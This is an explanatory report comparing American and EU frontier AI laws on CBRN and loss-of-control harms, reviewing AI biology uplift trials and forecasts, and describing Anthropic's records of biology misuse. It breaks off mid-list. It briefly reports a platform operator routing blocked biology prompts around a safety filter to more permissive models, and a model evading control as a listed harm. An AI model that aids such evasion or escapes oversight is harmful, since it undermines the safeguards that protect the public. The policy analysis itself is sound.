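# Should AI safety laws focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms?

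## Which harms do frontier AI laws cover?

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California and New York have passed such laws, the European Union's AI Act has comparable rules, and a bill in the US Congress would set national rules. The law firm Fisher Phillips writes in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* that New York's law deals with catastrophic harm from highly capable systems, while most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

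Frontier AI laws usually list help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons first among the harms they cover. Chemical weapons poison people, biological weapons spread disease or toxins from living things, and radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. All of these laws also cover some cyberattacks, and most cover loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer or user. The dispute is therefore about whether CBRN weapons deserve the most emphasis, how large a harm must be before the law applies, and what the lists omit.

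In the American laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The amount of computing used in training is a rough stand-in for what a model can do. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a model has "high-impact capabilities" above 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission.

### From company policies to statutes

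AI companies listed dangerous capabilities before legislatures did. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These frontier frameworks work in much the same way. The company names a capability that could do great harm and sets a level at which the danger becomes serious. It tests new models against that level and commits to stronger safeguards for any that reach it. All three companies' first lists covered CBRN weapons risks (only biological ones in Google DeepMind's case) and dangerous kinds of autonomy.

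The tests soon gave lawmakers something to cite. When New York's bill passed the state senate in 2025, the announcement, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, pointed to OpenAI's own finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of helping novices. (Uplift trials, which compare people working with and without AI, are a more direct test of that.)

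California then made frameworks compulsory for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires them to write, publish and follow one. The legislature acted because it found that, although the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice make a similar commitment, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises.

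SB 53 lets each company decide which test results count as dangerous, but the statute defines the kind of harm that the company's framework must address. The definition matters in practice because a developer that never tests for a harm outside it has not violated SB 53.

### Two conditions for a catastrophe

American frontier AI laws define the harms they cover by a size threshold and a list of causes. An event must meet both, so even a huge loss from an unlisted cause falls outside the law. The laws also exclude some events that meet both conditions.

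| Text and its term | Size threshold | Causes | Exclusions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024), "critical harm" | Mass casualties (no number); for causes other than CBRN, also $500 million or more in damage | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited oversight; other harms of comparable severity | Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere; harm without a material contribution from the model | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |
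| California SB 53 (2025), "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful oversight; a model evading control | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm without a material contribution from the model; loss of share value | Law since 29 September 2025 |
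| New York RAISE Act as passed (June 2025), "critical harm" | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion or more in damage | CBRN weapons; crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention | None for public information; harm by another person counts only if the developer could have foreseen and prevented it | Signed December 2025, then replaced |
| RAISE Act as amended, "catastrophic risk" | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
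| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, "catastrophic risk" | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, with cyber weapons added to CBRN | As in SB 53 | Introduced 23 July 2026; no House floor vote by mid-September |

CBRN weapons are one of several harms listed in SB 53, but the only one for which a model's help to a human wrongdoer counts. Cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft count only if the model carries them out with no meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a chatbot to plan and steer an attack on hospital networks that destroyed $3 billion of property, the definition would not cover it as long as the gang stayed in charge of the model. The definition would cover the same gang using the same chatbot to make a nerve agent and seriously injure 60 people.

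The gap was narrower in 2024. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model that gave people precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could cause a critical harm. The bill's list of harms also ended with "other grave harms" of comparable severity, an open category that every later American text has dropped. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would restore part of the coverage by listing cyber weapons alongside CBRN weapons, so that helping a human attacker would count for both.

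The exclusion for public information matters most for biology and chemistry, where a lot of knowledge is already in textbooks and journals. Under SB 53, a risk does not count if it comes from information that the public could already find, in much the same form, without using a general-purpose AI model. In effect, the law covers only marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to existing sources. The exclusion is harder to apply when a chatbot gathers facts from forty papers, puts them in order and explains to a beginner why a step keeps failing. No public source offers all of this in a similar form, even though each fact is public. A developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the exclusion applies to such help, and the answer may decide how much the weapons clause covers in practice. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same limit would apply twice, because the weapons clause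 itself covers only assistance "that is not publicly available".

New York's original version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had no exclusion for public information. It counted harm by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement text from the New York State Senate (2026) copies California's definition almost word for word. It broadened the law by lowering the casualty threshold from 100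 to just over 50 and making a model's evasion of control a separate cause of covered harm, but narrowed it by excluding harm from public information. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

California's SB 53 became narrower as it moved through the legislature. In September 2025, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed late changes that merged a separate category of "dangerous capabilities" into catastrophic risk, added the exemptions for public information and lost share value, and limited some reportable incidents to those that result in harm.

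That definition may yet become the national one. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces the bill to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would override state laws on the same matter, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and an Illinois bill, SB 315, as its targets. In late August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was still pressing for a September committee session on the bill, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.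 Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September and none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### The fight over SB 1047

The American definitions look so alike because of California's 2024 argument over SB 1047, a bill by the San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener that attached heavy duties to its list of critical harms. Developers would have had to be able to shut their models down completely, withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans, and could have faced liability for harm from models under their direct control, according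 to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support.

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, involved critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. Newsom accepted that there was a problem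 to solve, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Supporters of the bill found this unpersuasive. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in a statement that Sen. Wiener's office published, called the veto a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the law has to regulate how developers build a powerful system, because a state that permits unsafe development has no way to enforce limits on how people then use the system. Of Newsom's two complaints, only the one about uses is an argument against a focus on weapons. If the bill should have addressed hiring, lending or medical decisions, the remedy is a different list of harms or a different law. The natural remedy for his other complaint, that small models can be as dangerous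 as large ones, is to cover more models for the same catastrophic harms.

After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts that included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, delivered its final report in June 2025. It judged that the evidence had grown since its March draft, both for models adding to CBRN risk from novices and for concerns about loss of control. The legislature relied on the report in SB 53. In the bill's findings, it wrote that the report and hearing testimony reflected advances in capability that could pose catastrophic risk, and it named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the main worries.

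SB 53 kept most of what Newsom had criticised, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a list of harms headed by CBRN. The legislature acknowledged, however, that smaller companies' models might later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. SB 53 also placed lighter duties on developers than SB 1047 had. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in a July 2025 analysis that the new bill, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. The enacted law consists mainly of requirements to publish, assess and report.

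### The European list

The EU's AI Act covers a broader range of harms. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. That impact may come from a model's reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no threshold for casualties or financial damage.

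The details are in the safety and security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties under the AI Act that it helps companies meet are binding, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. A signatory must always assess four risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out:

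- CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors.
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably.
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including by human attackers.
- Harmful manipulation: distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

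The American definitions have no counterpart to the entry on manipulation. The entry on cyber offence covers a gang that uses a chatbot to carry out cyberattacks, a case that SB 53 leaves out.

A signatory must also look for systemic risks beyond these four, drawing on examples that include major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. This list is much longer than any in American frontier law, but the duties attached to it are weaker. For CBRN and the other three risks, the signatory must analyse the risk, write scenarios and decide whether the level is acceptable. It has to do the same for discrimination or mental health only if it first judges the risk to be systemic, and one condition is that the risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.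 A company that considers bias in good faith and concludes that much weaker models show it too can therefore leave it out of the full analysis.

### Four invented incidents

The differences are easier to see in particular cases. Each incident is assumed to involve a model above the computing thresholds, unless otherwise noted, and a developer that is subject to SB 53 and has signed the EU Code.

In the first case, someone makes a toxin with a chatbot's help and injures 12 people. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so on the most natural reading the developer has nothing to report. But a reportable incident includes harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and a prosecutor might argue that an attack that could have injured hundreds was such a risk even though it largely failed. Under the Code, the developer must send the EU's AI Office an initial report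 within 15 days if the model's involvement led to serious harm to even one person's health, and within 10 days if someone dies.

If the same toxin injured 60 people, the answer under European law would not change. The incident would meet California's definition if more than 50 of the injuries were serious, the chatbot gave expert-level assistance, and the information was not available elsewhere in a similar form. The developer would then have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the chatbot had only repeated a published recipe, the incident would fall outside the definition regardless of the number of victims.

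A cyberattack that an AI agent launches without human supervision is among the causes of harm SB 53 lists. If the attack causes $2 billion in losses, however, only damage to property or loss of property counts. A fall in the victim's share price does not, so an attack whose losses were mostly lost market value would not qualify. The Code sets shorter deadlines for this case than for the toxin: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

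The last incident is a hiring model that unfairly rejects 100,000 applicants. It affects far more people than the other three incidents combined, but SB 53 does not cover it because nobody dies, no property is lost and unfair selection is not a listed cause. Applicants in California would have to rely on employment and discrimination law. The Code does not cover the incident if the model is a specialised product, because its safety chapter applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. If the employer's tool runs on such a model, the developer should have considered the risk of discrimination, and a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights calls for a report within 15 days.

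## How much does AI help someone make a biological weapon?

AI models now give useful help with the planning and desk work behind a biological weapon, especially to people trained in biology. Researchers call such help "uplift", meaning how much better people do with AI than with other resources, such as the internet. It is less certain that AI helps beginners with the laboratory work. In the only large trial, researchers found no significant uplift, but they used models from mid-2025, and too few participants succeeded to rule out a moderate benefit.

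Most of the evidence on CBRN weapons concerns biology. The CBRN section of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the safety report for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, covers mainly biological threats and tests. One reason is that a disease can spread far beyond the place of an attack. When Anthropic had experts probe a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the biologists considered events much worse than COVID-19, while the chemists considered attacks with more than 3,000 casualties. A nuclear weapon could also kill a great many people, but its maker would need enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply.

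Models also do very well on written biology tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The research group Epoch AI found that models were approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests related to biological risk. But these tests examine a model on its own, so they cannot measure uplift. Two uplift trials in 2024 found no statistically significant benefit. RAND (2024) had teams plan a mock biological attack, and OpenAI used written questions.

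### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the comparison in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and switched off the safety filters that normally screen dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

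The participants worked without guidance for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

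Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

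The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, and better evidence that it did not greatly increase what novices could do. The nonprofit Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly reports "some confidence there was not a large effect".

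There were signs of a smaller effect. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, although it met that standard among participants who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the work after the pipetting exercise into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are sequential and anyone who starts a task well is likely to be ahead at several later steps too.

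The team pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. The most plausible reading of all the results is still that AI gives a modest benefit.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous process. But they could work only during study hours and had to stop after eight weeks, while a determined attacker could keep going. Many also used the models only in limited ways. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

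### Larger gains on paper

The effect is much bigger when the whole task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026), a study by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than novices using them.

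The fourfold improvement partly reflects a low starting point. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The study was also small. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 with technical backgrounds typically did one programming task each.

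Participants in both trials had models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so progress in AI cannot explain why the gains were so much larger on a computer. The difference is probably due to the kind of task. On a computer, a novice can simply submit a chatbot's correct answer, but in a laboratory the novice has to recognise that the answer is correct and carry it out by hand.

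AI also helps trained biologists, at least when they write plans. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons background 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and they did significantly better than six who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan, and the best had two critical failures. The groups were too small for fine comparisons between models. For example, the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures in an earlier trial under slightly different conditions, which would make it better than Opus 4.6.

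Later system cards show further progress in planning exercises. In June 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise in which pairs of one biologist and one AI specialist used Claude Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist outscored all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. In September, Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. These results suggest that AI can make up for much of a biologist's lack of specialist knowledge, but they do not directly measure how much the model helped, because every team had it.

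The models still had serious weaknesses in attack planning. In the June trial, five three-person teams used Mythos 5 to plan a biological catastrophe, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model tended to propose complicated designs and overestimate their chances of working. In September, reviewers noted that users who knew enough to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors, while others built on them. This is a particular problem for novices because they need the most help and are least able to check it.

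As a precaution, Anthropic treats these models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. It judges that they cannot yet replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons, although it called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

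Tests of OpenAI's models had similar results. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, outside testers found that the model gave experts meaningful uplift, but that the experts still had to supply judgement. OpenAI reported in November that two leading pandemic scientists had found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at inventing new biological threats in a test (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). OpenAI also had the model run a simulated laboratory project spanning several weeks, but wrote that it had no threshold yet for concerning uplift.

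### Tacit knowledge and bad advice

Many sceptics argue that the real barrier to biological weapons is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily pass on in writing. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the historical case in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and scientifically trained members, but its attempts to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. The Soviet Union had far greater resources, but when it moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, written instructions were not enough. The plant needed years of work and experienced staff from older facilities.

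Kathleen Vogel makes a related argument in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) about the poliovirus that American scientists built from its published genetic sequence in 2002. Some commentators feared that others could easily copy the work, but Vogel argued that it had depended on laboratory skills that the published paper did not convey. If she is right, a chatbot that supplies more text would not remove the main obstacle, which is a lack of those skills.

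Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, and can learn to follow a procedure and spot common failures in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose a failure nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

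The Active Site trial's results give some support to both sides. More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to keep human cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks.

Some of those failures had little to do with manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right pieces on a computer before assembling them by hand. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) finished the task, which made the assembly look like the main obstacle.

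The notebooks, however, show that many participants had requested the right pieces along with several wrong ones, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. The true success rate for the hands-on work may be lower, since people who chose correctly were probably more capable in general. But the transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice. This fits the original trial, where completing this same task was the only one of the 22 steps on which the AI group fell behind.

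Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. The 2025 trial therefore probably understates what novices could do with current AI. Only a new laboratory trial could measure by how much, because a participant whose cells have died will still fail even with correct advice about DNA.

### What the forecasts can support

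These trials don't measure the probability of an attack, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, in 2025. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

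The increase is 1.2 percentage points, which gives a minimum number of additional expected deaths:

0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 a year

This is an average over many possible years, most of which have no such epidemic. It is a minimum because every epidemic covered by the question kills more than 100,000 people. If the average epidemic killed a million, the figure would be 12,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 1.5% estimate is doubtful. OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. Taken literally, the forecast implies that the risk has already risen to 1.5%. Yet *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that when the Institute later surveyed a different panel of 77 people, the median was 0.3% again. The new question was slightly broader because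 it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so a higher number would have been less surprising.

The later panel also predicted the Active Site results. Its median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Forecasters have thus underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult written test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate.

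After learning the results, the panel lowered its median risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked people what risk they would estimate if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. The median estimate was 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if AI brought no such gain. By the same arithmetic as before, that difference amounts to roughly 400 expected deaths a year, a third of the earlier figure.

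Individual estimates vary widely. In the later panel's first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which separately estimated yearly deaths from attacks by lone individuals, also found high uncertainty among its 11 reviewers, although their medians were similar to the author's. Ten years without such an epidemic would not settle the question, because the chance of that is 86% if the yearly risk is 1.5% and 97% if it is 0.3%.

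The figure of 1,200 therefore shows why a small probability can justify attention when the possible harm is so large, but it is too uncertain for a legislature to use to estimate the value of a particular rule. The 2025 experts thought safeguards could greatly reduce the risk. They estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly risk would be 1.25%, but that it would be only 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

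### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

The evidence on chemical weapons is much thinner, but some of it suggests that AI helps at least as much as it does in biology. In Anthropic's June trial, seven chemists with doctorates used Mythos 5 to plan an attack with a novel agent, while three others had only the internet. The group with the model did significantly better, and Anthropic described the overall uplift as moderate. Separately, experts who probed the model rated its help with chemistry at or near the level of a specialist, above the median rating for biology. The plans looked plausible, but they depended on untested physics and on scaling up production, which the model could not solve.

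When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in September, two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it zero, the score for adding nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Three experts are too few to settle the question. Specialised software can also suggest dangerous chemicals. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in its Japanese edition, recounts that an AI drug-discovery system, run in reverse, generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. A list of molecules is still far from a weapon, since someone has to make the substance, keep it stable and spread it. Aum Shinrikyo managed this with the nerve agent sarin, killing people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, after its biological attacks had failed.

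There appear to be no published uplift trials for radiological or nuclear weapons. Secrecy is one likely reason, because governments classify much of what a realistic nuclear uplift trial would have to cover. Anthropic's 2026 system cards assess "chemical and biological" risks and leave the other two out of that category. The case for including radiological and nuclear weapons in the law therefore rests on the damage they could do and on general reasoning about AI, with almost no public measurements, though the lack of trials is not evidence that AI gives no help.

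## Are rules on AI models the right way to reduce weapons risk?

Rules on AI models can reduce weapons risk when a company runs the model on its own computers, because the company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. The rules are much weaker once anyone can download the model, and they don't restrict the materials an attacker needs. For biological weapons, the older measure of making DNA suppliers check their orders has the broadest support. Rules on models are still a useful addition, partly because some attackers would never need to order DNA.

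### Four premises

The case for making CBRN weapons the top priority of AI law rests on four premises: the harm would be vast and hard to reverse, developers would not bear its full cost, testers can detect a model's ability to help make such weapons before release, and a short list of regulated dangers limits officials' power.

The premise about scale is strongest for biology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that by 2023 or 2024 the company already saw that AI might one day produce biological weapons that could threaten millions. A contagious disease keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped, whereas chemical and radiological damage mostly stays local and a nuclear weapon needs material that AI cannot supply. Scale is therefore a better argument for focusing on pandemics than on all four kinds of weapon. It also fits poorly with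 the American threshold of just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, since a train crash can cause that many.

AI companies have too little reason to pay for preventing a pandemic, according to a standard economic argument, because a company whose model helped cause one could lose no more than it owns, a tiny fraction of the damage. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that governments could not leave the development of AI solely to private companies, and warned that a system that helps people understand biology may also help them build weapons.

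Sceptics can answer that reputation and lawsuits already make companies careful. Anthropic uses a filter to restrict many biology questions on its recent models, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that no American law required the company to build it. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company with catching and publishing the misuse attempts, but called it bad news that these efforts were voluntary. A competitor is free to do less, and users who are refused can switch to its model.

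Testing before release suits weapons risks better than most other harms. Before the public has access to a model, a tester can ask it to plan how to recover a virus, whereas discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses the model. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants independent testers to examine the models and the government to have the power to block those that pose unacceptable risks.

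But the tests now offer less reassurance than they did. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), evaluations clearly showed that the company's 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. A laboratory trial would be more informative, but by the time the results of the Active Site trial came out, newer models had replaced the ones it tested. Lawmakers therefore have to decide what should happen when a test is inconclusive.

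The last premise is that a government that could block any model it considered harmful could use that power to punish a company for its politics. Amodei would therefore limit the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. He does not include chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, so even this prominent argument for a short list does not support a focus on all CBRN weapons.

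### Five cases from Anthropic's records

Anthropic's threat report, published in September 2026, is rare public evidence of what people actually ask a chatbot to do. It describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons:

- A grant application proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests.
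- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave limited help with planning and data analysis.
- A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
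- A state-supported researcher built an atlas of venom toxins and a system for optimising them. The declared goal was new medicines, but some of the molecules act on targets linked to paralysis.
- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports.

These cases show that scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service go to some trouble to use its models for research with both peaceful and military uses, but not that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it denies that the cases are evidence of imminent threats. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the pathogens were existing public health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. Researchers might also hide their location simply because they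 want the best tools. Outsiders can't determine whether the research was meant for weapons, because Anthropic withheld the names, countries and specific agents.

The cases are also poor evidence about novices, because the people involved were working scientists. They are useful to lawmakers as evidence of how the safeguards performed. The filter worked well on the topics it was designed for. Anthropic also banned the operator of the platform behind the chikungunya request, but the operator returned within days and then modified the platform to send sensitive biology prompts to more permissive models. This supports the argument that one company's caution is not enough, although an American law would not bind a foreign developer either.

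The toxin cases exposed a different weakness in the filter, which cannot distinguish a painkiller project from a weapons project from the questions alone and so, by design, let most of that work through. Anthropic concludes that companies should offer their strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked. A law that required only filters would not address this weakness.

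### Measuring what AI adds

Critics of the weapons focus often ask for evidence of marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues set out a method for estimating it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They designed it for models that anyone can download, and found that earlier research was insufficient to establish how much risk these added. The method has six steps, which work for biological weapons as follows:

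1. Specify the threat. Suppose a small group with basic laboratory training wants to rebuild a known virus from synthetic DNA. A state laboratory would need a separate analysis.
2. Estimate the risk without the model. Methods for rebuilding viruses from DNA have been public for more than two decades, and the group could find many of them online.
3. List the existing defences. Many large DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily, and laboratory work is difficult. Developing or possessing biological agents for use as a weapon has been a federal crime since 1989, with a maximum sentence of life in prison, as Fortune (2026) explains.
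4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk. In the trials so far, AI gave large gains in desk work and no statistically significant gain for novices in the laboratory.
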